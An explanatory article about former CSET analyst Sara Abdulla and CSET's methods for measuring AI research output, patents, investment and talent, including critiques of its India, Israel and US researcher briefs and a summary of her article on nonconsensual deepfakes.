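# Sara Abdulla and CSET's data on AI research, talent and safety research

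## Sara Abdulla's work at CSET and how CSET counts AI research

Sara Abdulla is a former data research analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University. CSET studies how new technologies affect national security and writes mostly for policymakers. Much of its work on artificial intelligence (AI) involves counting the AI papers a country's researchers publish, the patents its inventors file and the money its companies raise. Abdulla worked on CSET's data briefs, short reports based mainly on its own datasets.

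A claim like "China publishes more AI papers than any other country" depends on which databases researchers search, which papers they count as AI research, and how they assign papers to countries. These choices change the numbers, sometimes by a lot.

### Career and publications

Sara Abdulla has a neuroscience degree from Georgia State University in Atlanta, with a minor in philosophy, according to her CSET staff page. Before CSET, she was a research assistant for the CDC, the US public health agency, where she helped track intestinal diseases. She had probably joined CSET by March 2021, when it published a brief on India that she wrote with three co-authors. She had left by July 2023, when CSET described her as a former analyst in the author notes to *Voices of Innovation*, a brief on leading AI researchers in the United States. According to her public profile (Abdulla, 2025), she is now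 studying at Northwestern University for both a law degree (JD) and a PhD in media, technology and society.

Abdulla's staff page lists about two dozen items under "Related Content". These are connected to her, but she didn't necessarily write them. One is a notice about CNBC citing a CSET data snapshot. CSET's credits and citations list her as an author of the India brief and of *Voices of Innovation*, so the table separates those two from the other dated titles.

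| Type | Title | Date | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country studies | *Mapping India's AI Potential* | March 2021 | Named author |
| | *Quad AI* (United States, Australia, Japan, India) | May 2022 | Related content |
| | Country Activity Tracker (online tool) | August 2022 | Related content |
| | *Financing "The New Oil"* (Israel) | May 2023 | Related content |
| Talent | *China's AI Workforce* | November 2022 | Related content |
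| | *Voices of Innovation* | July 2023 | Named author |
| Patents | *China's Robotics Patent Landscape* | August 2021 | Related content |
| | *Trends in Robotics Patents* | November 2021 | Related content |
| | *Bayh-Dole Patent Trends* (federally funded inventions) | August 2023 | Related content |
| Data snapshots | *Exploring CSET's PARAT* (a tracker of companies' AI activity) | February 2022 | Related content |
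| | *Examining Patent Data in PARAT* | March 2022 | Related content |

The page also links to further snapshots on CSET's map of scientific research and on US education data.

### Building the merged corpus

No single database holds all the world's research papers, so CSET combines several into its "merged corpus". *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) lists six sources. Dimensions and Web of Science are commercial indexes of scholarly work, and Microsoft Academic Graph was a similar index that Microsoft discontinued in 2021. China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI) supplies Chinese-language literature. arXiv hosts papers that researchers post, often before peer review, and Papers with Code links machine learning papers to their software.

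The same paper often appears in several of these sources, each with its own numbering system. *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney et al., 2021) explains how CSET removed duplicates from an earlier version with four sources. CSET first stripped accents, punctuation and spaces from titles, abstracts and authors' surnames to eliminate trivial differences. It then compared records on six points: title, abstract, surnames, year of publication, DOI (a permanent identifier that publishers assign) and references. Two records that agreed on at least three points counted as one paper. CSET used references only to match records within a single database.

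In a second pass, CSET looks for near-duplicates among papers from the same year. It joins each title to its abstract and runs a fuzzy matching algorithm over the text, three characters at a time. Records that are similar enough also count as one. The whole procedure reduced 382.8 million records to 237.6 million unique documents.

Some duplicates can still get through. For example, a team might post a preprint in 2019 and publish it at a conference in 2020 under a new title and DOI. The matching abstract and surnames give the pair two points in the first pass, which requires three. An unchanged title would have given it the third. The second pass compares only papers from the same year, so it also misses the duplicate, and the paper counts twice.

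### Deciding which papers are about AI

CSET tried finding AI papers by searching for words like "neural network", using a list of about 100 terms that its analysts refined by hand in early 2019. Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020) tested the list in *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text* and found that it missed more than half of the relevant papers. It worked best on papers from 2019 and steadily worse on older ones, because the field's vocabulary keeps changing.

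Dunham and colleagues instead based their definition of AI on how researchers label their own papers. Researchers who post to arXiv choose subject labels for their papers, and editors review the labels. The team counted six computer science subjects as AI: artificial intelligence, natural language processing, computer vision, machine learning, multiagent systems and robotics. They treated papers with any of these labels as positive examples and all others as negative ones. They then trained a classifier on the papers' titles and abstracts, using SciBERT, a language model already trained on scientific text. The classifier can also label papers that never appeared on arXiv.

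Precision and recall measure how well such a classifier works. Precision is the share of the papers it flags as AI that are about AI, and recall is the share of all AI papers that it flags. Researchers often combine precision P and recall R into one score, F1 = 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are. In the 2020 test, the keyword list had a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.43, for an F1 of 0.55. The classifier had a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.85, for an F1 of 0.84.

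Schoeberl and colleagues later trained a newer model on more papers and raised precision to 89% and recall to 87%. Their test set held 234,353 papers, of which 37,136 carried an AI label. At those rates, the model finds about 32,300 of the AI papers, misses about 4,800, and wrongly flags about 4,000 others. Because the two kinds of error nearly cancel, the total is only about 2% too low, which makes the model more reliable for counting AI papers than for listing them.

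But this test used arXiv papers, which is where the labels came from. Nobody has labelled the rest of the merged corpus, so nobody can measure the classifier's accuracy there directly. Schoeberl and colleagues also tried it on papers from 13 leading AI conferences, where it recognised 81% of them, compared with 50% for keywords. The 81% slightly understates the classifier's performance, since a paper at an AI conference need not be about AI. For example, the classifier rejected a study of Silk Road, the anonymous online marketplace, which seems reasonable. It also rejected a paper on optimisation algorithms for networks from one of the main machine learning conferences, which looks more like a mistake.

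Schoeberl and colleagues compared four methods of identifying AI papers on the same 72 million publications, all from 2010 or later. They used keywords, the arXiv classifier, Microsoft's subject categories and clusters of papers that cite one another. About five million papers counted as AI under at least one method, but only about 595,000 did under all four. The share of AI papers with an author at an American institution was 13% or 14% under every method. China's share ranged from 35% with citation clusters to 44% with keywords, so the choice of method alone can change it by nine points.

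Trends over time have a similar problem. The 2020 classifier did better on recent papers than on older ones, mostly because arXiv provided more training examples from recent years. If it misses more AI papers from 2011 than from 2019, some of the measured growth between those years is an artefact. Dunham and colleagues sensibly suggest comparing the results with those of models trained on separate periods.

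### Assigning papers to countries

Last, CSET assigns each paper to a country by the address of the institution that an author lists, not by the author's nationality. A professor who was born in Delhi and works at Stanford counts for the United States. When a paper's authors work in different countries, or one author has posts in two countries, each country gets credit for a whole paper.

When each country's share is the percentage of papers with at least one author there, the shares can add up to more than 100%, because a paper with authors in two countries counts for both. In a hypothetical set of five papers, one comes from a team in India, one from a team in the United States and one from a team in China. Another has one author in India and one in the United States, and the last has one in the United States and one in China. India then has two papers (40%), the United States three (60%)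 and China two (40%), for a total of 140%.

Splitting the credit for joint papers would measure each country's share of the credit, not the share of papers it took part in. India would get one and a half papers, the United States two and China one and a half, so the shares would be 30%, 40% and 30%. The order would stay the same, but the American lead would shrink from 20 points to 10. Whole counting favours countries that collaborate a lot, and its shares can't be read as parts of a total because it counts joint papers more than once.

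In the 2021 version of the corpus, Rahkovsky and colleagues had 104.9 million articles to analyse, but 40.6 million of them had no known country because the software couldn't interpret the address or there was no address. CSET assumed that Chinese-language articles from CNKI came from China, which added a country for only about 2% of articles. The proportion without a country is smaller for recent AI papers. It was 18% for those that the arXiv classifier found in 2023, which is still more than the American share of 14%. The missing addresses would distort the comparison between countries if they came mostly from one country's journals, but not if they were spread evenly.

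### What publication counts miss

The clearest gap is unpublished work. A company that develops a new training method and keeps it secret adds nothing to its country's total. AI research has been unusually open, but analysts at CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which runs public data tools, note in *Red-hot topics in AI research* that some of this openness may be starting to change. If so, a country whose companies do much of its best research could seem to slow down when its researchers have only stopped publishing their findings.

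The classifier works only on English text, but most documents have an English title and abstract even when the paper itself is in another language. About 15% of the publications in the version of the corpus that Schoeberl and colleagues used appear only in a language other than English. For papers in Chinese, they recommend a keyword search. Their list has 35 Chinese terms and 104 English ones. They had not tested the Chinese keywords directly, and the English ones missed half of the leading conference papers.

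Such gaps are hard to interpret, and Japanese is an example. The 2021 corpus held 12.1 million documents with Japanese titles, but only about half a million had any citation or reference that CSET could observe. Rahkovsky and colleagues conclude that most of the others are probably not scientific articles. They may well be right, since 3.7 million of the 4.5 million documents with a Japanese institution had such links. But they also report that matching references works less well outside English, so some real papers have probably dropped out too.

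ETO's Research Almanac, a public tool that tracks research topics, covers only English-language articles. This makes its figures easier to interpret but excludes articles in other languages.

Finally, a count gives a landmark paper the same weight as a minor one. The usual remedy is to look at citations, which can change the ranking. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts China slightly ahead in research on autonomy (self-driving vehicles and similar systems) between 2019 and 2024, with 19% of articles to the United States' 18%. But the two countries tie among the most cited tenth of articles, at about 26% each, and the average American article has 143 citations to the average Chinese article's 120. Citations are also biased, as Abdulla and her co-author Husanjot Chahal acknowledge in *Voices of Innovation*, because well-connected researchers tend to cite one another and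 overlook newcomers.

### The deepfakes article

Since leaving CSET, Abdulla has also written about AI risk. Her article *Are Deepfakes "Ab"Normal Enough?* appeared in 2025 in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, a magazine for security researchers and engineers. It is about nonconsensual deepfakes, which are sexual images or videos of real people made with AI without their agreement.

Abdulla treats these as the latest form of image-based sexual abuse, which is older than the technology, and argues that social as well as technical conditions may enable it. She proposes a norm-shifting framework, in which safety measures should try to change what people regard as normal and acceptable. She explained why when she announced the article: "Policy can set rules, but culture defines what people actually do." If the abuse is older than the technology, the attitudes behind it will outlast any particular tool,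 and banning one app won't change them.

Changing a norm also avoids a risk of some technical defences, because it doesn't require anyone to read private messages. IEEE Security & Privacy's *Call For Papers* for a special issue on gender and sexuality in online safety notes that scanning content on people's own devices can threaten free expression.

Some evidence suggests that the norm against making such images without consent is unsettled. Henry, Beard and Given (2026), in *'It's still abuse'*, surveyed 7,231 people in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and examined how judgments shift with who the target is, the target's relationship status and how someone used the material. However, a survey of attitudes can't show that changing those attitudes would reduce the abuse.

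The serious objection is that norms work slowly and the tools are already here. For *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, Flynn et al. (2025) interviewed 10 perpetrators and 15 victims in Australia, and they stress how easily people can access and make deepfakes. They want countries to work together to regulate the availability of the tools, along with searches and advertisements for them. When almost anyone can make a convincing fake, a small minority who ignore the norm can do a lot of harm, even if everyone else strongly disapproves. Making the tools harder to find would hinder that minority without anyone having to persuade them.

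Twenty-five interviews cannot show which approach would prevent more abuse. Flynn et al. also look at how perpetrators justify and minimise what they did, and a change in norms would make such excuses harder to believe. Abdulla calls shifting norms "essential", which is compatible with also regulating the tools. The objection is strongest as a point about order, because a government that can restrict the tools this year has little reason to wait for the culture to change first.

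## Comparing countries: India's AI potential and the Country Activity Tracker

In March 2021, CSET tried to measure India's AI capacity as a whole, which its analysts thought nobody had yet done. In *Mapping India's AI Potential*, Chahal, Abdulla and colleagues (2021) compared India with other countries on talent, research, patents, investment and cloud computing. They left out data because the data an AI system needs depends on its task, and a rough proxy like population size could mislead. The other five are also hard to measure directly, so the team chose a proxy for each.

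### Talent

The proxy for AI talent was the number of people graduating in engineering. The number of computer science graduates would have been a closer match, but China doesn't publish it, and India and the United States classify computing degrees differently.

In 2016–17, India produced almost twice as many master's graduates in engineering as the United States but less than a third as many PhDs. It had 31 master's graduates for every new PhD, compared with about six in the United States. Only 2.5% of India's higher education institutions ran doctoral programmes, and many students went abroad instead. Between 2015 and 2017, an average of 783 Indians a year earned engineering doctorates in the United States, equal to 21% of the number who earned them in India.

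Engineering is a loose proxy for AI talent because it includes civil engineers who will never work on AI and excludes mathematicians who do. This loose definition inflates the count at both levels, so the shortage of PhDs is a more convincing finding than the size of the talent pool.

India looks stronger on a measure based on LinkedIn profiles. In 2019, AI skills were about 2.6 times as common among Indian members as the global average, and ETV Bharat reports a figure of three times from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. But Chahal and colleagues suggest that India may score well partly because it lacks people with other high-tech skills.

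### Research and citations

In CSET's merged corpus, the team found 84,384 AI papers from 2010 to 2019 with at least one author at an Indian institution. This put India fourth in the world, just behind the United Kingdom and ahead of Germany and Japan, both of which spend far more on research. About 5% of India's AI papers were on speech recognition, compared with 2% worldwide, perhaps because India has so many languages.

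India fell to fifteenth when ranked by citations. I would be wary of this ranking if it rests on the total in the endnotes, which is 18,188,313 citations, or about 216 per paper.

ETO's data show an average of 11.4 citations for Indian AI papers from 2019 to 2024. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, but that can hardly explain a nineteenfold difference. A year later, CSET ranked India in the top ten by citations after adding only one more year of papers.

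The ranking also depends on whether one uses total or average citations. Multiplying ETO's article counts by its averages gives India about 2.1 million citations for 2019 to 2024. That places India fourth among the seven countries that publish the most AI papers, behind China, the United States and the United Kingdom. India comes last of the seven by average citations. There is good evidence that India's average is low, but not that India ranks fifteenth.

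### Foreign co-authors

Only 16% of India's AI papers had a co-author from another country, the lowest share among the ten largest producers. Indian researchers wrote 5,339 papers with colleagues in the United States, about five times as many as with any other country. Chahal and colleagues argue that the lack of foreign collaboration hurts the quality and impact of Indian research.

Their data show only that India is low on both collaboration and citations. Other parts of their brief suggest a common cause, since India trains few PhDs and spends relatively little on research. In surveys, scientists name lack of money as one barrier to working with foreign colleagues, and it could easily make their research less influential too. Foreign researchers may also seek out Indian partners whose work is already highly cited.

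If Indian papers with a foreign co-author get twice as many citations on average as papers by Indian authors alone, doubling their share from 16% to 32% would raise India's average citations per paper by only 14%. More generally, if a paper by Indian authors alone gets *c* citations on average and one with a foreign co-author gets *k* times as many, the overall average at a 16% share is *c*(0.84 + 0.16*k*).

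In ETO's data, the average American paper has about three times as many citations as the average Indian one. Even if every Indian paper had a foreign co-author, *k* would have to be nearly 5 to close that gap. Collaboration probably helps, if only because a foreign co-author brings new readers, but it's unlikely to be the main explanation. A better test would compare papers by the same Indian researchers, in the same field and year, with and without foreign co-authors.

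Indian researchers also publish relatively little at the most selective venues. Outlook Business' *India Ranks 14th in the World, Below USA, China in AI Research* describes a study of ten leading conferences, where India contributed 1.4% of papers between 2018 and 2023.

CSET's *Quad AI* (2022) extended the analysis of collaboration to the Quad, a security grouping of the United States, Australia, India and Japan. Researchers in the four countries produced nearly 650,000 AI papers between 2010 and 2020, more than the European Union and Southeast Asia's ASEAN countries combined. But most of the collaboration within the group involves the United States. CSET's *Summary of Quad AI*, which lists Abdulla among its four contacts, reports that 22% of India's internationally co-authored papers had American co-authors. Australia, India and Japan each wrote less than 4% of theirs with either of the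 other two, and each worked more with China than with them. Figures in the 2021 brief imply that the American share of India's papers was about 40% rather than 22%. The two studies may have counted papers with authors from three or more countries differently.

### Patents

An inventor who wants patent protection in several countries has to apply in each, so one invention can produce many documents. The team grouped these documents into patent families, one per invention, and counted the families. India had no AI patent families from before 2002. Between 2002 and 2019 it ranked eighth, slightly ahead of Russia and France.

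The team assigned each patent family to the country where the inventor first filed, although the brief's summary calls these patents "Indian-owned". A patent counts as Indian if an American company's lab in Bangalore files it first in India, but not if an Indian startup files it first in the United States.

AI patent applications in India grew tenfold between 2012 and 2018, about as fast as AI patenting worldwide. Grants dipped slightly in 2018, probably because of delays, since applicants in India have up to 48 months to request an examination. Transport, which includes self-driving cars, made up 3% of India's AI patent families, compared with 24% worldwide.

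CSET also lists two 2021 briefs on patents among Abdulla's related work. One covers China's robotics sector, which has grown dramatically since 2011, and the other covers global trends in robotics patents from 2005 to 2019.

### Investment

To measure investment, the team used Crunchbase, a commercial database of companies and deals, and found 361 privately held AI companies in India. They counted venture capital, private equity, and mergers and acquisitions between 2015 and 2019. This leaves out publicly traded companies and what other firms spend on AI internally. The omission could be serious in India, where big companies file many of the AI patents.

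Many investors never reveal how much they paid, so CSET reports two totals. Disclosed investment is the sum of the published amounts. Estimated investment also counts each undisclosed deal at the median amount for deals at the same stage, in the same country and year. Suppose three startups disclose early funding rounds of $1 million, $2 million and $12 million, and a fourth doesn't disclose its amount. Disclosed investment is $15 million. The median is $2 million, so estimated investment is $17 million.

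The median limits the effect of one huge deal, but only if there are enough disclosed deals to compare. CSET's *Financing "The New Oil"* (2023), a report on AI investment in Israel and its neighbours, lists $384 million in disclosed investment and $15.5 billion in estimated investment for Saudi companies. An estimate 40 times the disclosed total is hard to trust. It may be a mistake, or CSET may have had only one deal to work from, a very large one, and used it as the median for several others.

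In the India brief, Chahal and colleagues write that investment "nearly tripled" after 2018, a rise of almost 200%, but they also report a rise of more than 400% from 2018 to 2019, citing a chart that uses 2015 as its baseline. The baseline can't explain the difference, because dividing both years' figures by the same number doesn't change the percentage growth between them.

"400%" and "nearly tripled" can describe the same growth if the 400% means percentage points of the 2015 level. For example, if investment was 100 in 2015, 210 in 2018 and 620 in 2019, it nearly tripled in the last year, while the line on the chart rose by 410 points. This is the most likely explanation, and it would make "nearly tripled" the right description of the year's growth.

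One year's growth can depend on a few deals. The team attributes most of India's jump to large mergers and acquisitions, such as Reliance Industries' purchase of Haptik, which makes conversational AI for customer service. Israel is a more extreme case, since Intel's acquisition of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, accounted for $15.3 billion of the $15.9 billion that Israeli AI companies raised in 2017.

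Israel had 1,323 private AI companies, twice as many as the rest of the region combined. They raised $25.6 billion in disclosed investment between 2010 and 2021, and an estimated $33.6 billion in total. CSET mainly examined whether Chinese investors might gain access to sensitive technology. It found that they had joined few deals, and fewer since 2019. CSET's one-page summary of *Financing The New Oil*, which lists Anthony Ferrara and Abdulla as contacts, still recommends closer US-Israeli cooperation to address the risk.

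The report puts the American share of disclosed capital at 61%, but deals that included American investors came to more than $22 billion, about 86% of $25.6 billion. The lower figure probably comes from counting a deal once for each country whose investors took part, which inflates the total. Neither percentage shows how much the American investors paid, because investors rarely disclose their individual contributions.

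India remained far behind the leaders in private AI investment after its 2019 surge. Digital Watch's *India among few developing nations with strong AI investment* cites United Nations figures for 2023 of $1.4 billion in India, $7.8 billion in China and $67 billion in the United States. Private AI investment in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

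### Cloud computing

Training AI takes a lot of computing power, and India did not make its own AI chips. The team therefore used spending on cloud computing, where companies rent computers over the internet, as a proxy for India's computing capacity. Indian businesses spent $2.5 billion on public cloud services in 2018, or 2.4% of what American businesses spent. Cloud services made up 6% of Indian businesses' IT budgets, compared with a world average of 7.9%.

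Chahal and colleagues had less confidence in this measure than in the others. The figures came from industry sources that gave little detail about their methods. They also left out companies' own data centres and included cloud services unrelated to AI. Forecasts were also unreliable. India spent about $3.16 billion in 2020, below even the industry's conservative projection of $3.9 billion.

The team recommended that India build a central cloud facility for AI. The government has since created a similar programme, though it pools computing power from several providers. The Centre for Society and Policy (2026), a Bengaluru research centre whose project has support from Amazon's cloud business, reports that by May 2025 the programme had secured more than 34,000 GPUs, the processors used to train AI. The original target was 10,000. By November, it had allocated 22,754 of them, and its 194 registered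 users included universities, startups and government bodies. GPU counts measure AI capacity better than cloud spending does, but they don't show how much people use the GPUs.

Microsoft and Amazon have also committed a combined $52.5 billion to AI infrastructure and operations in India, according to ThePrint (2026).

### The Country Activity Tracker

The Country Activity Tracker, which CSET launched in August 2022, lets anyone make comparisons like those in the India brief. CSET's *Country Activity Tracker (CAT)* lists Chahal, Jennifer Melot, Abdulla, Zachary Arnold and Ilya Rahkovsky as its developers. Three of them had also worked on the brief.

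The tracker covers research, patents and investment, but not talent or cloud computing, the two measures for which the India analysis relied on outside statistics. Users can compare countries within a subfield such as computer vision, and see which countries' researchers write papers together and which countries' investors back a country's AI companies.

The tracker's numbers don't always match the brief's. The brief identified AI companies by searching their descriptions for AI terms. The tracker's original method also counted companies that Crunchbase labeled as AI, or that a CSET database linked to at least one AI paper or patent. A tracker count above 361 for India would therefore not prove that its AI industry had grown.

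The patent figures are still based on where inventors file, and about half of the applications filed in the United States come from overseas. According to ETO's *Country AI Activity Metrics*, the dataset behind the current tracker, recent patent data are also incomplete because some patent offices take years to release them.

ETO last updated the tracker in December 2025. Its Research Almanac draws on the same corpus of papers and gives these figures for AI research from 2019 to 2024:

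| Country | AI articles | Share of world total | Growth, 2019–2024 | Citations per article |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| China | 459,932 | 25% | 119% | 22.3 |
| United States | 261,681 | 14% | 35% | 33.9 |
| India | 186,797 | 10% | 212% | 11.4 |

China's lead may be larger than this because many Chinese journals are missing from the underlying sources, according to Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), which republishes the tracker's figures. The United States does better on influence. In ETO's *The state of global AI research*, which covers 2017 to 2022, 36% of the most cited tenth of AI articles had American authors and 31% had Chinese authors.

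India has moved from fourth place to third since the 2021 brief. Other counts also show rapid growth, but they differ on the size of India's output. Digital Science's *Research on artificial intelligence* reports just over 17,000 Indian AI papers in 2023, up from under 4,000 a decade earlier, while ETO's total averages about 31,000 a year.

The six-year totals don't show how close India now is to the United States in the number of AI articles published each year. If output in both countries grew at a steady rate between 2019 and 2024, ETO's figures imply that each published about 50,000 in 2024. However, India's average article over the period had only a third as many citations as the US average.

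## Who the leading AI researchers in the United States are

In CSET's July 2023 brief *Voices of Innovation*, Abdulla and Chahal asked who the most accomplished AI researchers in the United States are, where they came from and whether they stay. If much of the country's best AI research depends on people from abroad, its visa rules matter for AI.

### Choosing the 217

CSET's merged corpus contained 3,151,289 AI papers from 2010 to 2021, and 460,609 of them had an author at a US institution. Abdulla and Chahal used these US papers to list the 100 researchers with the most AI papers, the 100 with the most citations and the 100 with the highest h-index.

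A researcher's h-index is the largest number *h* for which they have *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. Suppose a researcher's five papers have 50, 18, 6, 4 and 2 citations. Four of them have at least four citations, but not all five have at least five, so the h-index is 4. It would still be 4 if the first paper had 50,000 citations.

Researchers with different kinds of careers therefore appear on the three lists. A graduate student who helps with one famous industry paper can collect tens of thousands of citations but have an h-index of 1. Abdulla and Chahal found that a handful of people qualified as "top-cited" after writing only a few papers. Their most prolific author averaged 75 papers a year, and they acknowledge doubts about whether anyone can contribute meaningfully to that many. They kept the three measures because employers use them and because numbers are easier to compare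 than judgments of quality.

The resulting 217 people are everyone who appears on at least one list, although the brief calls them the "overlap" between the lists. Three lists of 100 have 300 places, so 83 of those places are repeats. Anyone on all three lists accounts for two repeats, so at most 41 people are on all three. At least 134 of the 217 are on only one list.

The cutoff at 100 is also somewhat arbitrary. On all three measures, the values drop sharply after about the 25th researcher and then flatten out, so there is probably little difference between the 100th person and the 101st.

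The corpus shows where people worked when they published, but not where they grew up, so Abdulla and Chahal looked people up by hand in LinkedIn profiles, CVs, official biographies, Wikipedia and press coverage. They recorded each person's country and employer as of September 2022, and labelled people "foreign-born or foreign-educated" if they found a birthplace, high school or degree outside the United States. They left the label off in unclear cases.

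### Gender, age and employers

Men made up 94% of the group (203 of 217), a larger share than in recent doctoral classes. CSET's *The Glass Classroom* reports that men earned four times as many AI-related research doctorates as women in 2011, or about 80% of the total, and just over three times as many in 2021.

Age probably explains part of the gap, since most of the 217 were late in their careers or retired, and twelve-year totals favour such people. A researcher who started in 2017 would need to publish 48 papers a year to match someone who published 20 a year throughout the period. Citation habits may also contribute. Abdulla and Chahal point to a study which found that researchers cite men more often than women.

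About 62% of the group worked at ten institutions. Google had 38 of these researchers, the University of California 21 and Stanford 17. Size explains some of this concentration, because the University of California is a system of campuses and the brief doesn't adjust for how many researchers each institution employs.

Abdulla and Chahal offer three explanations for the rest: elite institutions find it easier to publish and get cited, they have more money and computing power, and they attract the strongest people. Which explanation is right matters for funding, because if prestige brings in the money, some of it might do more good elsewhere. One study they cite found that prestigious universities were 65% more likely to win grants, but less prestigious ones produced 65% more publications per dollar. That study covered National Institutes of Health grants, however, and AI research may depend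 more on expensive equipment.

Most of the 217 researchers were mainly at universities when they published, but 61 of the 100 most cited worked in industry. In September 2022, about 74 of the 217 had only an industry job. If both figures use the same categories, most of the industry researchers were among the 100 most cited. A ranking by number of papers alone would have made the country's leading researchers look much more academic.

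### Born abroad or educated abroad

At least 152 of the 217 researchers, or 70%, were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Fifty came from China, 14 from India, 10 from the United Kingdom and 9 from Taiwan. Three came from Latin America and none from sub-Saharan Africa. The share was similar on each measure, with 71 of the 100 most published researchers, 69 of the 100 most cited and 77 of the 100 with the highest h-index being foreign-born or foreign-educated.

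CSET writes on its web page for the brief that nearly 70% of the top researchers "were born abroad", which is a different claim from the brief's. The brief's category would also include someone who grew up in Ohio and took a doctorate at Oxford. CSET's *Summary of "Voices of Innovation"* states only that most were born in other countries.

The cautious version is almost certainly right. It would hold even if 43 of the 152 were born in the United States, and probably far fewer were. According to an endnote in the brief, all but a few of the 152 had at least an undergraduate degree from another country, and Americans seldom go abroad for a first degree.

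The 70% figure could underestimate the share born abroad, because people who immigrated as children and went to American schools would be counted as foreign-born only if a public source mentioned their birthplace. Fewer than six of the 152 were recorded as born but not educated abroad, which seems low for a group this size.

### Co-authors in other countries

The researchers with foreign backgrounds also collaborated more across borders. Their average rate of international collaboration was 50% to 52% on the three lists, compared with 32% to 39% for the other researchers. The rate for the top researchers as a whole was no higher than the 48% for American AI research in general.

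China was the most frequent partner country for researchers of every background. Abdulla and Chahal report that 82 of the 217 researchers, or 38%, wrote at least one paper with someone in China. This is surprisingly low for people who published so much over twelve years, often with foreign colleagues. The accompanying chart covers researchers' most common partner countries, so the 82 may be those who worked with China more than with any other country. If so, more than 82 had at least one co-author there.

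The authors aren't surprised by China's position, because China publishes the most AI papers. Personal ties probably matter too, since 40% of the researchers with foreign backgrounds worked most often with people in their country of origin.

### The 87% stay rate

In September 2022, 87% of the foreign-born or foreign-educated group, or about 132 people, still had a position at a US institution. Some also had one abroad. The share who worked only for US institutions was 85% among the most published, 78% among the most cited and 73% among those with the highest h-index.

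People got onto the lists through papers they wrote in the United States, and those who stayed had more time to write them, so the 87% doesn't measure the share of talented immigrants who stay.

Suppose 100 equally productive researchers arrive in 2010, and each publishes ten papers a year. Half go home after three years with 30 American papers each. The other half stay and have 120 each by the end of 2021. If it takes 100 papers to make the list, only the people who stayed will be on it, and the measured stay rate will be 100% even though half left.

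Abdulla and Chahal concede in an endnote that this choice partly explains the "potentially high figure". They defend the choice by saying they set out to study people who are productive within the United States. That is reasonable for a profile of the current workforce, but the executive summary lists the 87% under "retention rates", where readers will easily take it as describing more than the current workforce.

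A better method is to pick the researchers first and then see where they go. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, follows 100 researchers with Chinese undergraduate degrees who were at US institutions in 2019 and had papers at that year's NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. By 2025, ten had left for Chinese institutions and three for other countries. The other 87 remained. CSET's figure is also 87%, by coincidence.

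This is stronger evidence that established researchers tend to stay, because leaving didn't remove anyone from the sample. But the sample is small and misses anyone who left before 2019. Institutions also count as American if their headquarters are in the US, so someone at an American company's lab in Beijing could be recorded as having stayed.

A stay rate also counts every departure equally. One of the ten who went back to China was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models.

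### Carnegie's 2026 talent study

The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026, covers researchers worldwide. Its design differs from CSET's in almost every respect:

| | CSET, 2023 | Carnegie Endowment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Top 100 by papers, citations or h-index | Authors of papers at NeurIPS |
| Sample size | 217 | More than 10,000 |
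| Period | 2010–2021 | 2025 |
| Place | United States | Worldwide |
| Foreign origin | Birth, schooling or a degree abroad | Undergraduate degree abroad |
| Source of backgrounds | Manual search | Search with AI tools |

Ma and Yang found that 41% of the authors worked in China and 34% in the United States, compared with 27% and 46% in 2022. They also found that 57% of the authors had earned their undergraduate degrees in China and 13% in the United States.

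These percentages imply a figure close to CSET's 70%. Authors with American undergraduate degrees made up 13% of the sample, and 89% of them worked in the United States, which is about 12% of the whole sample. Since 34% of the sample worked in the country, about two-thirds of the researchers there had been undergraduates elsewhere. The two methods are very different, so their close agreement is good evidence that the United States depends heavily on foreign researchers.

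Carnegie's 89% and CSET's 87% shouldn't be compared, because they cover different groups. Carnegie's figure is the share of American-educated researchers who work in the United States, whereas CSET's is about people who came from other countries.

For China, the equivalent figure rose from 57% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. The rise could come mostly from younger people who never left China, rather than from large numbers of Chinese researchers leaving the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang had already seen signs of this in earlier data. CSET's brief could hardly have detected such a change, because it covers only people who had published from US institutions, most of them well into their careers.

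Company secrecy may explain some of the shift, as it can with publication counts. The largest employer of the sampled authors was Google in 2022 and Peking University in 2025, but a company's researchers can drop out of a conference sample without moving if the company publishes less of their work. The 2022 study also used a much smaller sample, though sampling error alone is unlikely to explain changes of 12 to 14 points.

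### The visa argument

Abdulla and Chahal warn that the United States may find it harder to attract and keep leading AI researchers from abroad. Most of the researchers they studied probably arrived before 2010, when some routes to permanent residence were easier. Their main example is the EB-2 green card, for workers with advanced degrees or exceptional ability. Indian applicants whose cases came up for review in November 2010 had waited at least four years. By November 2022, the minimum was 11 years. The wait for Chinese applicants stayed at about four years.

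The queue is also getting longer. The brief cites a projection by the Cato Institute think tank that Indians who joined the EB-2 and EB-3 queues in 2018 would wait 54 years. Abdulla and Chahal note some improvements, such as clearer rules for the O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability and changes that let more science graduates work after their studies.

An 11-year wait plausibly puts people off, but the brief has no data on people who left because of a backlog or never came. One test would be to compare researchers from India and China, whose waits have diverged so much. If backlogs drive people away, Indians should have become more likely to leave. The brief gives no stay rates by country, and its 14 Indian researchers would be too few for a firm answer.

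The Carnegie Endowment data loosely fit the argument. The share of Indian talent working in the United States fell between 2022 and 2025, and Ma and Yang name tighter visa rules for Chinese graduate students as a likely reason more Chinese researchers stay home. But they also cite the growing number of jobs in China's AI industry, and their figures can't show how much each reason contributes. Faster green cards would do little to attract researchers who stay in China because the work there is good.

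### American degree programmes

CSET also looked at the next generation of workers in a five-part 2023 series on US degrees. Abdulla wrote the first part, *Leading the Charge*, according to a note in the fourth, *A Byte Out of the Gap*. Her staff page lists the other parts only as related content.

CSET's *Leading the Charge* used US Department of Education data to count degrees in AI-related fields. Between 2011 and 2021, bachelor's and master's degrees each rose by about 120%, but PhDs rose by only 33%. Three of the ten universities that awarded the most bachelor's degrees taught entirely online, while none of the top ten for doctorates did.

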